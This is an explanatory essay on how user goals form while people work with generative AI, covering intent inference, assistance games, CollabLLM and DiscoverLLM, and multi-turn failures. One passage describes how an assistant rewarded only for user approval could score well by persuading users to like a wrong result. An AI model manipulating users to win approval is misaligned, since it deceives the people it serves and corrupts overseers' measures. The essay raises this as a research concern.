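# User goals that form during interaction with generative AI

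## What it means not to have a goal yet

Developers mostly train and test systems that generate text, images or code on the assumption that users already know what they want, so that a good answer is one that matches it. But writers, designers and programmers often start with only a rough direction and work out what they want by looking at what the system produces. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and machine learning give different accounts of how this happens. The person may have had the goal all along without stating it, recognised it when it appeared, or formed it while using the system.

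In an invented example from *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), shortened here, a person asks a language model, a program that generates text, for "a personal essay about a hard lesson". The first draft is neutral and rather formal. After a few lines the person feels that it is wrong but cannot say why, so they write "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what type of unique tone they want, and they answer "not sure, something different". The second draft is intimate but too emotional. Only after seeing both drafts can the person say that they want a restrained essay that still reveals something personal. In the full version, they get there after a third draft that overcorrects and several more turns.

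### Goal, intent, preference, prompt

The person in the example had a goal at the start. They wanted a personal essay about a lesson they had learned through hardship. A goal is the outcome a person wants from a piece of work, however much of the detail they have settled, and this person had settled little of it.

Intent means the conditions that the goal places on what the system should produce. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, starting from a standard analysis in the philosophy of mind: a mental state such as a belief or a hope has a content, and the person takes some attitude toward that content. Someone can believe that it will rain or hope that it will. The content is the same, and it determines what would have to happen for the belief to be true or the hope fulfilled. Intent in this sense is only the content, a condition that a draft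 can meet or fail, whereas an intention is a person's commitment. An intent can come from a passing wish as easily as from a firm plan. For example, a person who types "maybe a unique tone?" is trying out a thought. A system that treats the phrase as an order, as nearly all the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed would, takes it more seriously than its writer did.

A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another, and people can have preferences about things they have never pictured. The essay writer may have always put down gushing memoirs and finished reticent ones, without thinking about this when they typed the request. Or they may have only developed a taste for restraint by reading a draft that lacked it. Much of the disagreement in this field is over which case is more common.

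The prompt, finally, is the part of the intent that the person puts into words, which here comes to seven of them.

### Three kinds of missing detail

A model that writes an essay from a seven-word prompt must decide many details that the prompt leaves open. Ram and colleagues sort these details into three categories, according to the state of the user's intent on each one. The distinction is useful because people tend to lump all three together as "ambiguity".

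An underexpressed detail is one the user has settled but not conveyed. The essay writer knows which lesson they mean, perhaps one from a friendship that ended over an unpaid loan, but didn't type it. An underconstrained detail is one the user left open and for which any reasonable choice will do. Whether the essay has six paragraphs or seven is probably underconstrained, as is the day of the week on which the story opens. An indeterminate detail is one the user has not settled but does care about, such as the essay's tone. Shown alternatives, the user would accept some and reject others, and would form a preference in the process.

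Two of these categories have their roots in the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as elements of partial plans. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but puts off deciding what route to take and whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. Bratman, Israel and Pollack call this structural partiality. They consider it sensible because people have limited time to think and cannot foresee how the world will change, so a highly detailed plan for the far future is mostly wasted effort. A partial plan still rules out options that conflict with it, and the person has to fill in enough of the open parts for it to succeed. Similarly, a request for a personal essay about a hard lesson rules out a poem or a list of tips but leaves the tone for later.

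Ram and colleagues say that both underconstrained and indeterminate details arise because the user's plan is incomplete. The two differ in whether the user needs to settle the detail. An underexpressed detail, by contrast, is one the user has already settled but not fully stated.

Applying Bratman's idea of partial plans here stretches it a little. In his bookstore example, the open questions are about means, and the person can judge the options by whether they get the book, which either card does. The tone of an essay is part of the end itself. The person can't use the settled part of the plan to judge whether the second draft is right, so they have to get their standard from somewhere else.

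The prompt alone doesn't distinguish the three kinds, because it is the same in each case. Suppose three people each ask for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first wants a wry tone and assumes this goes without saying. The second would be content with any tone that isn't embarrassing. The third is the person in the example. If the model asks what tone they would like, the first can answer, the second has no preference, and the third says "not sure, something different".

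Asking the user therefore helps to sort the cases, but not cleanly. People can know what they want and be unable to say it. Ram and colleagues give the example of a parent who has no doubt about which of their toddler's antics are mischief but couldn't spell out a rule for deciding. The person with the wry tone in mind may likewise answer "not sure", even though the detail is underexpressed. Indifference is also hard to identify. Ram and colleagues count a detail as underconstrained if the user left it open "whether deliberately or without considering it", but someone who never considered length may turn out to have strong feelings about it on receiving four thousand words.

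Ram and colleagues built these categories to describe designs. They coded 198 published systems by what each design presupposes about its user, reasoning that nobody can recover a user's state of mind from a paper's description of a system. The same terms work well enough for describing people, but saying that a particular person's missing tone was indeterminate, rather than just hard to put into words, takes evidence about that person.

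### The gulfs between wanting and getting

Human-computer interaction had terms for this problem long before language models. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes two gulfs between a person's goals and a machine. To cross the gulf of execution, the person has to translate what they want into actions the machine accepts. To cross the gulf of evaluation, they have to perceive what the machine did, interpret it, and compare it with what they wanted. A bath with separate hot and cold taps has both gulfs. The bather cares about temperature and total flow, but each tap controls only the flow of hot or cold water, and with two spouts it can be hard to tell whether the mixture is right.

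Norman's user "starts off with goals", an assumption that the essay example calls into question. But he also noted that comparing the result with the goal often leads to new goals and intentions, and one of his examples is close to the essay. Someone prints a draft of a letter, decides that it doesn't look right, and only then forms the intention to improve its appearance. After more problem solving, this becomes the definite intention to change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs. Throughout, the letter writer keeps the same overall goal of getting a message to someone.

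Language models narrow the gulf of execution, since people can state what they want in their own words. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) argue that the difficulty of forming and expressing intentions then becomes more prominent. Interface designers used to take the forming of intentions for granted. They could design a bold button without knowing why a user wanted a word in bold. A person writing a prompt, however, has little to do except form intentions and express them. The paper uses "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates the model's abilities well enough to get a good result.

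They divide it into three gaps: not knowing what the task should be, not knowing how to instruct the model to do it, and not knowing what to expect of the output. Their example is a retirement toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" may yield something generic. A better prompt asks for a heartwarming toast for a best friend, about five minutes long, with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course. (The names of the gaps are less dependable than the descriptions. In 2024 the gap about the task was the "capability gap" and the gap about the output the "intentionality gap"; Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, use the two names the other way round.)

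Of the three, only not knowing what the task should be involves an unformed goal. Suppose the essay writer already knows they want restraint with something personal showing through. They may still word the prompt badly and get prose that is merely stiff, because small changes in wording can change the output a good deal. They may also not know what the model is likely to produce from such a request, or whether it could produce something better. These are real obstacles, but the writer's goal is already complete.

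The division is less clear in the detailed argument than in the list. Subramonyam and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of judging outputs to users not forming clear intentions. Someone who states a bare goal without planning has no benchmark of their own for the text, and will struggle to tell whether the model could do better. This describes the essay writer reading the first draft fairly well, but that writer's difficulty comes from not having settled on a tone, and would go away once they did. The gap about the task also covers more than unformed goals, since it includes people who know what they want but cannot spell out how to get there.

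Subramonyam and colleagues advise users to envision before prompting, which means exploring plans for the piece in their heads, as if writing it, and putting what they come up with into the prompt. This seems right for the toast, since most of what the longer prompt adds (the friendship, the retirement and the golf) is underexpressed detail that a minute's thought would bring out. It is less clearly right for the tone of the essay, if the person can't judge a tone without reading some of it. But Subramonyam and colleagues want the thinking done first because people tend to fixate on the first solution they see, a tendency with experimental support in the work they cite. They also conjecture that people with less developed intentions may fixate more.

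### Three views, and where they part

There are three accounts of where the essay writer's tone came from. On the elicitation view, the writer had it from the beginning and the system's task was to draw it out. On the discovery view, the writer had it in latent form and could recognise it only on seeing an option that matched it or, as in the example, options on either side of it. On the construction view, the writer formed it during the exchange, and a different exchange could have produced a different tone.

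An essay can involve both discovery and construction. The user surely already had the story of the loan to tell, but whether they discovered or constructed the tone is contested. Calling the tone indeterminate does not settle the question. Ram and colleagues define an indeterminate detail partly by what the user would accept or reject, which suggests an existing disposition, and partly by the user's forming the missing condition in the process, which suggests construction. Kim and colleagues, who adopt the discovery view, distinguish the two more sharply. They hold that under discovery an assistant can bring up only possibilities toward which the user is already disposed, whereas under construction it could direct them to new ones.

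The views differ on four questions. The first is whether people's wants change when they see outputs. On the elicitation view, the two drafts changed only what the system knew about the person. On the discovery view, they changed what the person knew about themselves. Only the construction view holds that the want itself changed. Discovery and construction would be hard to tell apart from one conversation, because in both the person starts out unable to say what they want and ends up able to.

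That is why it matters whether other outputs would have led to a different result. Suppose the second draft had been comic and self-mocking. If the person had wanted restraint all along, they should have rejected that draft too and kept going until they saw something closer. If they were forming the goal as they went, they might have been just as pleased with the comic essay. Ram and colleagues make a similar claim about systems that offer a set of candidates, that a different set would have produced a different intent, but they describe this as the mechanism and do not test it. Testing it is awkward because nobody can unread a draft, so the evidence has to come mainly from comparing people who saw different drafts. Even if those people ended up with different essays, that would not prove they had formed their goals along the way, since someone with a latent wish for restraint may settle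 for comedy when nothing better is on offer. Showing them the restrained version afterwards and seeing whether they switch would be stronger evidence.

Whether a user already has a goal matters for intent inference, which means estimating what a user wants from their words, choices or other behaviour. Intent inference commonly relies on the fixed-target assumption that what the user wants exists before the interaction and does not change during it. Under that assumption, each rejected draft adds evidence about the same goal. But if the drafts helped to form the goal, the system is estimating something its own guesses have changed, and a user who said "not sure" early on was describing their state accurately.

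A system can ask what tone the person wants, which is quick and leaves the decision with them, provided they know. If they would recognize it when they saw it, showing them several short openings is likely to help more than asking another question. If they are still making up their mind, the choice of openings will have some influence on what they end up wanting. For example, three raw, confessional samples and one restrained one would bias the result toward a confessional tone, even if nobody intended that.

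## First view: the goal exists and the system must uncover it

The elicitation view starts from the observation that people often leave out details they already know, because spelling everything out is tedious and a listener can usually guess the rest. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, call this a natural tendency in conversation and cite studies of chat logs in which incomplete instructions are common. If the missing details are in the person's head, the system's problem is hard but well defined, because a right answer exists.

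### Inferring a hidden goal

Suppose the essay writer does have a tone in mind, and that it is warm, wry or restrained. Before the writer says anything about tone, the system needs a probability for each, known as a prior. It might take these from the tones that other people ended up with when they asked for personal essays. Say the prior is 0.5 for warm, 0.3 for wry and 0.2 for restrained.

The system also needs a model of how a user with each goal would act. The most common one in machine learning is the Boltzmann rule, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises. Under this rule, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is how much the option is worth to them and β is how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always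 choosing the best option.

Now suppose the system shows the writer a warm opening and a restrained one and asks which is closer to what they want. Let an opening be worth 1 to a writer who wants its tone and 0 to anyone else, and set β to 2. A writer who wants restraint then picks the restrained opening with probability 0.88, and one who wants warmth picks it with probability 0.12. A writer who wants a wry essay has no reason to prefer either opening, so they pick the restrained one with probability 0.5.

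The writer picks the restrained opening. The system applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior for each tone by the probability of this choice under that tone, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The products are 0.06 for warm, 0.15 for wry and 0.18 for restrained, which rescale to 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46. Restrained was the least likely tone and is now the most likely. Wry has also become more likely, although the writer never saw a wry opening, because the choice was strong evidence against warm and hardly any evidence against wry.

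A rejected draft or a change of wording works the same way, so every turn of the conversation can sharpen the estimate. But the estimate is only as good as the model of the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the Boltzmann rule allows only for random mistakes, while people also make systematic ones (for example, the framing of a choice affects what they pick). They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that a person is trying to get the opposite of what they want. A more realistic problem is an essay writer who picks the first option because they are tired, since the system would count that choice as a preference.

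### When a question is worth asking

The same method gives the system a reason to ask questions, since the answers can reduce its uncertainty. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. To calculate it, the system multiplies each tone's probability by the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability, then adds the results. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.49 bits.

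The expected information gain of a question is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Suppose the system asks "Do you want it warm?" and the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A yes leaves no uncertainty, while a no leaves wry at 0.6 and restrained at 0.4, or 0.97 bits. The average is 0.49 bits, down from 1.49, so the expected gain is 1 bit. "Do you want it restrained?" has a lower expected gain because the system already assigns a high probability to no.

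| Question | Expected gain (bits) | Chance that the next draft has the right tone |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Do you want it warm?" | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| "Do you want it wry?" | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| "Do you want it restrained?" | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| "Which of the three?" | 1.49 | 1.0 |

The last column assumes that the system then writes in whichever tone is most probable. In that column, the questions about warm and wry help the next draft equally even though they differ in bits, so information and usefulness are not quite the same. Answering a question also takes the user time, which the table leaves out. If the system were already 95% sure of the tone, it would often do better to write the essay without asking.

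An answer of "not sure" gives the system no information if the writer is equally likely to say it whichever tone they want. Bayes' rule then multiplies all three probabilities by the same number, and rescaling returns them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the system expects a "not sure" half the time, the expected gain from asking about warmth is only half a bit.

The answer "not sure" can be evidence of which tone a writer wants if it is more likely under one tone than another. Perhaps restraint is harder to name than warmth or wryness, so a writer who wants it says "not sure" with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a writer who wants either of the others. The answer then raises the probability that the writer wants restraint from 0.2 to 0.5. The elicitation view can therefore handle users who are bad at describing what they want, but it cannot represent a writer with no tone in mind, because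 each of the three hypotheses assumes that the writer wants a particular tone.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016) modeled this kind of inference as a game between a person and a robot. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. The researchers noted that this is a poor way to teach the robot because, for example, someone making coffee efficiently doesn't stop to show where the spare beans are.

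In their game, the person and the robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person sees θ at the start but the robot doesn't, though both know the prior over its possible values. The game defines θ as static, which formalizes the fixed-target assumption and excludes people who are still learning what they value.

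In their worked example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer a stronger preference for staples than the person has and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So the person should give up 0.02 now to gain about 4 later.

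The game therefore gives both sides a reason to communicate, even though communication isn't a separate objective. The robot benefits from learning and the person benefits from being clear, which could mean asking for something slightly different from what they would have made for themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that in the best joint strategy the robot needs to track only the current state and its current belief about θ. They noted that this strategy assumes the two can coordinate in advance, which real people and robots can't.

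They also varied how rational the robot assumes the person to be. The robot did worst when it assumed near-random behaviour, from which it could learn nothing, or near-perfect behaviour, under which many different goals would lead to the same actions. It did best with an assumption between the two. In the essay example, this would mean treating the writer's words as good evidence without assuming they chose every word with care.

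Researchers now usually call these assistance games, and for years they studied only small ones. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe earlier work as using grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible goals, where the human might want lemons or gemstones. Their own game takes place in a version of the building game Minecraft, where a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The goal is a full arrangement of blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each correct block placed or removed earns a point, and each mistake loses one.

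A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's early attempts to build were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. The resulting behavior is similar to the essay example, but on a larger scale. If the assistant builds the walls too high and the person removes one block, the assistant removes the other extra blocks.

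With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% and saved four actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

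Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated users. Those that simply maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Those trained to copy recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best training partner combined imitation with planning. This supports the criticism of simple rationality models, but also shows that the elicitation view doesn't depend on one.

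The experiment is good evidence that a system can infer a very complex hidden goal from a person's behaviour and be useful before it knows the whole goal. But the experimenters supplied the goal. In the recording sessions, people had to copy a target house shown as a transparent blueprint over the game, so nobody had to decide what kind of house they wanted.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, as working well in practice but lacking a proof that they learn to play optimally. It proposes learning procedures meant to have such a proof.

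### Simulated users with something in mind

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the approach could apply to language models. The chat messages would be the actions and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant completed the task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had built a similar setup a few months earlier in *CollabLLM*.

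Developers usually train assistants by rewarding each reply on its own. Clarifying questions then score poorly, because a reply that attempts the whole task looks more helpful. To fix this, Wu and colleagues had a user simulator, a language model playing the user, continue the conversation for a few more turns during training, and rewarded the reply based on how the extended conversation turned out. Part of the reward came from comparing the final result with a reference solution, and the rest came from a penalty for length and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

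The simulated user has a goal, g. In the writing task, g is an existing Medium article. In the others, it is a programming or maths problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes start with an imprecise understanding of their own needs, but g is fixed and complete from the first turn. Kim and colleagues differ from them on this point.

One of their examples shows where the training helps. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lowercase and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The trained model first asks which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, then writes code that passes all the tests. These details are clearly underexpressed, and asking is the right way to get them.

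The main result is an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the best baseline, the same small model (Llama-3.1-8B) instructed to ask questions. That figure averages relative gains on three tasks, and the absolute gains are modest. Correct maths answers rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and working programs from 11% to 13%. The relative gain was smallest on writing, where the goal is least like a specification: the score for similarity to the original article rose 5%, from 35.0 to 36.8. Ratings of interactivity rose by 46.3%, but interactivity was part of what the training rewarded.

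Wu and colleagues also tested whether CollabLLM asked for clarification at the right time, using questions that other researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous questions and 4% of the clear ones. CollabLLM did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, but also on 28% of the clear ones. On the information-gain account, asking about the clear ones was a burden with no benefit. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile overall depends on how harmful a wrong guess is compared with an unnecessary question, which the test doesn't measure.

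In a study of 201 people who wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. This evidence is more persuasive than the simulations because real people were writing things of their own. It is less clear that it supports the elicitation view. One participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", which suggests that its questions did more than retrieve what the participant already wanted. Another complained that the assistant asked them to repeat information they had already given.

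### A complete request, delivered in pieces

The second complaint describes a common failure. Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions with known answers and split each into pieces that together contained the same information. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. A simulated user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then reveals at most one more fact per turn. The simulated user has the full specification from the start, so the setup fully meets the fixed-target assumption.

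The assistant can wait, ask or answer at any point. Suppose it knows the rate and the target of 60 but not yet about the melting. It could answer three hours, which is right only if nothing melts. Learning about the melting changes the answer to five hours. A system that had kept its uncertainty open could easily give the new answer, but one that had committed to three hours would have to retract it.

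Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, the strongest being GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations over six tasks. Performance was 39% lower on average when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score fell from 97% to 73% on writing Python functions and from 93% to 46% on database queries. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so dividing the instruction into pieces did not by itself cause the drop.

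Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. The score in a good run, at the 90th percentile, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then hold on to their earlier answers when new information arrived. Splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause the problem in the two models they tested for this. Repeating at every turn everything the user had said so far recovered only 15–20% of the loss.

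Newer models do only slightly better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* covers a re-test by Laban's team in which the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python tasks. Training aimed at the problem helps more. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a small model improved from 45% to 72% on instructions given in pieces after training that used its own answers to complete instructions as examples of good final answers. The paper calls this kind of failure "largely closeable". *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists other remedies, including resetting the model's context. Models still try to answer early. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where assistants could look things up, 44% of their turns were attempts to answer and 41% were requests for clarification.

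Laban and colleagues note the limits of their study. Their simulated users always end up providing everything the task needs, and the tasks have analytical solutions. They didn't test creative writing. The simulated users also never change their minds. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examines that case by comparing conversations in which the user clarifies, rejects or revises a request with matched single-turn versions. The drop of a third or more therefore occurs under conditions that suit the elicitation view as well as any could. The system often gets the task wrong even though the user knows exactly what they want and eventually says all of it.

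### What a settled target makes possible

Many requests fit this view. Someone who wants a database query for last month's unpaid invoices has a settled target. So does the friend writing the retirement toast, at least as far as the name, the friendship and the golf are concerned. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the field for treating preferences as static and complete, accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh everything on a single scale. But none of the experiments above measures how many real requests have a settled target. The researchers supplied the target in the simulations and the Minecraft game, and Wu and colleagues designed their writing study around people with only a rough idea of the piece.

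Having a target also makes it possible to measure whether a system succeeded. Laidlaw and colleagues count the blocks that differ from the blueprint, and Wu and colleagues run the code. Comparing the result with a target is a cruder measure for writing. In CollabLLM's writing task, which scores similarity to an original article, an excellent essay that didn't resemble the article would score poorly even if the person who asked for it loved it. But if the only measure of success is whether the user likes the result, an assistant can score well by talking them into liking it. Laidlaw and colleagues make this argument against training on human ratings, since raters can be fooled. In an assistance game the reward depends on the goal, so an assistant earns nothing by persuading the user that the wrong house is the right one. For a coding assistant, they suggest hiding some of the tests from the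 user, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user would never notice.

This seems to me the best reason to keep the elicitation view where it applies, and a reason to be wary of giving it up too early.

 

When the essay writer answers "not sure", this view also implies ruling out more ordinary explanations before concluding that they have no tone in mind. The question may have been too open, in which case the writer could still reject "funny" and "formal". They may have mentioned the tone three messages ago and the model lost track of it, as the models in Laban and colleagues' tests lost track of facts. Or they may have wanted to see a draft and not bothered to think about the question.

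A system can check each of these with little effort, by asking a narrower question or by restating what the user has said so far and asking what is missing. These checks also matter for research on how goals form. If people end a long conversation wanting something they didn't ask for at the start, the conversation may have changed what they wanted, but it may also be that nobody asked them properly before the first draft, or that the model dropped one of their requirements and they gave up on it. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to ask people good questions before showing them any output, to find out what they could already say about their goal.

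## Second view: users recognise a goal they could not have stated

On the discovery view, some people have a goal but would fail such a test however good the questions were. The essay writer who answers "not sure" may be one of them. Asking them again to describe the tone does not help, but showing them a restrained paragraph, or even a badly overwrought one, gives them something to react to.

Kim and colleagues give the fullest formal version of this view in a method they call DiscoverLLM. They define what it means for a goal to become clear during a conversation, build a simulated user whose goals become clear in that way, and train language models to help that user.

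### A set of wants that grows

Kim and colleagues represent what the user wants at turn t as a set of requirements, I_t. Over a conversation of T turns the set can only grow:

I_0 ⊆ I_1 ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

A user might begin with the requirements "a poem" and "includes an animal" and end with "a haiku" and "includes a tabby cat". At each turn there is also a set of possible refinements, R(I_t), which are requirements the user has not formed but would adopt if they came up in the conversation. For someone who already wants a pet in the poem, R(I_t) might contain a cat or an indoor setting.

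Whether a refinement joins the user's wants depends on the assistant's reply, r_t. The function φ(r_t, I′) equals 1 if the reply engages the refinement I′, either by asking directly about it or by containing an example of it, and 0 otherwise. The user's wants then become:

I_{t+1} = I_t ∪ {I′ ∈ R(I_t) : φ(r_t, I′) = 1}

The user keeps every goal they already had and adds every available refinement that the reply touched on. If the reply touched on none, their goals stay the same, even if the reply is well written.

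Under the last rule, users can mention only what is already in I_t. Someone who has got as far as "pet" cannot ask for a cat, only for something like "maybe another type of pet?" The model differs here from the elicitation view. The user cannot answer "what type of pet?" because they don't have a type in mind yet, but a poem about a cat would let them recognise the cat as what they want.

To turn this into a program, Kim and colleagues arrange the requirements in trees, with general requirements at the top and more specific ones below. The possible refinements at any moment are then the undiscovered children of requirements the user has already discovered:

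R(I_t) = {v ∈ V : parent(v) ∈ I_t, v ∉ I_t}

V is the set of all requirements in the trees. In the animal example, nobody can discover "cat" before "pet".

### From an animal to a cat

For example, a tree might have "includes an animal" at the top, "includes a pet" below it, and "a cat" and "indoors" as children of "includes a pet". The simulated user starts out aware only of "includes an animal".

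Near misses, meaning related but wrong options in a reply, also help the user discover a requirement. A requirement can be undiscovered, emerging or discovered, and the user can hint at an emerging requirement but not state it. Each requirement has a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each near miss is worth 0.25. If the near misses in a reply add up to more than the threshold, the requirement moves up one state and the threshold resets. If not, the threshold drops by their total, so their effect accumulates over several turns. Suppose the thresholds are 0.4 for "pet" and 0.6 for "cat".

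1. The user asks for a poem with an animal in it, and the assistant writes about a wolf. A wolf isn't a pet, so it counts as one near miss. That is worth 0.25, which is below 0.4, and the threshold for "pet" drops to 0.15. The user can say only that something about the animal feels off.
2. The assistant offers a few lines about a fox and a few about an eagle. Two near misses are worth 0.5, so "pet" becomes emerging and its threshold returns to 0.4. Now the user can hint that a more domestic animal might be better.
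3. The assistant writes about a dog asleep in a kitchen. A dog is a pet, so the user discovers "pet", and the kitchen also lets them discover "indoors". The dog is a near miss for "cat", whose threshold drops to 0.35. The user asks for another type of pet.
4. The assistant asks whether they would like a cat, a rabbit or a parrot. Naming the cat is enough, and the user says they want a cat.
5. The assistant writes the poem, which now meets every requirement in the tree.

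(By the formula, "indoors" would have to wait a turn, because "pet" was not yet in the user's set when the kitchen appeared. The simulator is more generous and keeps working down a branch within a single reply.)

If the first draft had happened to be about a cat in a kitchen, it would have uncovered the whole tree at once. An unlucky sequence of drafts could leave the user stuck at "animal" for all five turns, the length of every simulated conversation in the main experiments.

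The near-miss rule fits the essay example, in which the writer learned from drafts that were wrong in different ways. But the rule is crude because it counts near misses without considering what they have in common. Under this rule, a fox and an eagle are as useful for learning what "pet" means as a fox and a wild dog. A real reader probably learns more from some contrasts than from others.

### Trees made from finished work

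Nobody can observe what a real user is disposed to want, so Kim and colleagues worked backwards from finished pieces. They used stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, journalistic articles, and SVG drawings, which are images written as code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the requirements that each piece satisfies. It then rewrote the list several times in more general terms, so that "tabby cat" became "cat" and then "pet", and sorted the results into trees. It also wrote a short opening request that mentioned as few of the top-level requirements as possible. Gemini 3 Flash played the user and judged which requirements each reply had touched.

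An average piece yielded about 27 requirements in five or six trees, roughly three levels deep. To check the trees, 38 crowdworkers rated 314 pairs of a requirement and its supposed refinement. In 86% of the pairs the two addressed the same aspect of the piece, and in 85% of those the refinement was meaningfully more specific, so about 73% of pairs passed both checks. Kim and colleagues argue that the faulty pairs don't favour any model, since every model is tested on the same trees. That keeps the comparisons between models fair, but more than a quarter of the pairs still don't show the step from vague to specific that the theory describes.

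### The reward and the training

A reply earns one point for each requirement it brings the user to discover, minus a penalty for length:

R(r_t) = (|I_{t+1}| − |I_t|) − min(λ × max(0, tokens − τ), 1)

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. For most of the training, λ was 0.001 and τ was 250. A reply of 850 tokens that uncovers two requirements earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points, and a reply of 200 tokens that uncovers one earns 1. The penalty never exceeds one point, so length can cancel the reward for at most one requirement.

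A reply with several options gets credit for a requirement if any one of them meets it, so this reward favours variety. The length penalty, which discourages long menus of options, had little effect. In a test without it, replies grew by only about 2% and the average discovery score rose from 46.6 to 48.7.

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. To create the training data, they had two other models reply to the simulated user at every turn. GPT-4o-mini had no special instructions, and GPT-4.1 was told to explore possibilities with the user. They kept the reply with the higher reward and continued the conversation from there. GPT-4.1's reply was chosen in 73% of turns in creative writing but only 54% in technical writing, an early sign that exploring helps less when the piece is a news article.

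They then compared four training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the winning conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to favour the winning reply over the losing one at each turn. The third method applies SFT and then DPO. The fourth adds GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own replies and learns directly from the reward. They tried this fourth method only on Qwen.

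### Results in simulation

The discovery score is the share of requirements that the simulated user had discovered after five turns, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a complete final piece, and a judging model (GPT-5.1) checked how many of the most specific requirements the piece met. The comparison models were the untrained model, the same model with instructions to be collaborative, and, for Llama, CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues had trained to ask follow-up questions.

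| Model and domain | Discovery: best comparison model | Discovery: best DiscoverLLM variant | Requirements met: best comparison model | Requirements met: best DiscoverLLM variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 36.0 | 35.9 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 39.0 | 45.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
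| Qwen, technical writing | 41.3 | 48.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 48.9 | 35.6 | 38.8 |

The gains are modest, and they look slightly larger in the table than they are, because the best variant differs across rows and columns. In creative writing, the Llama variant that helped the simulated user discover the most (a discovery score of 42.4) met only 28.4% of the requirements in its final piece, less than the untrained model's 30.0%. On drawing, Qwen trained with SFT and DPO scored 42.6 for discovery, well below the untrained model's 47.0.

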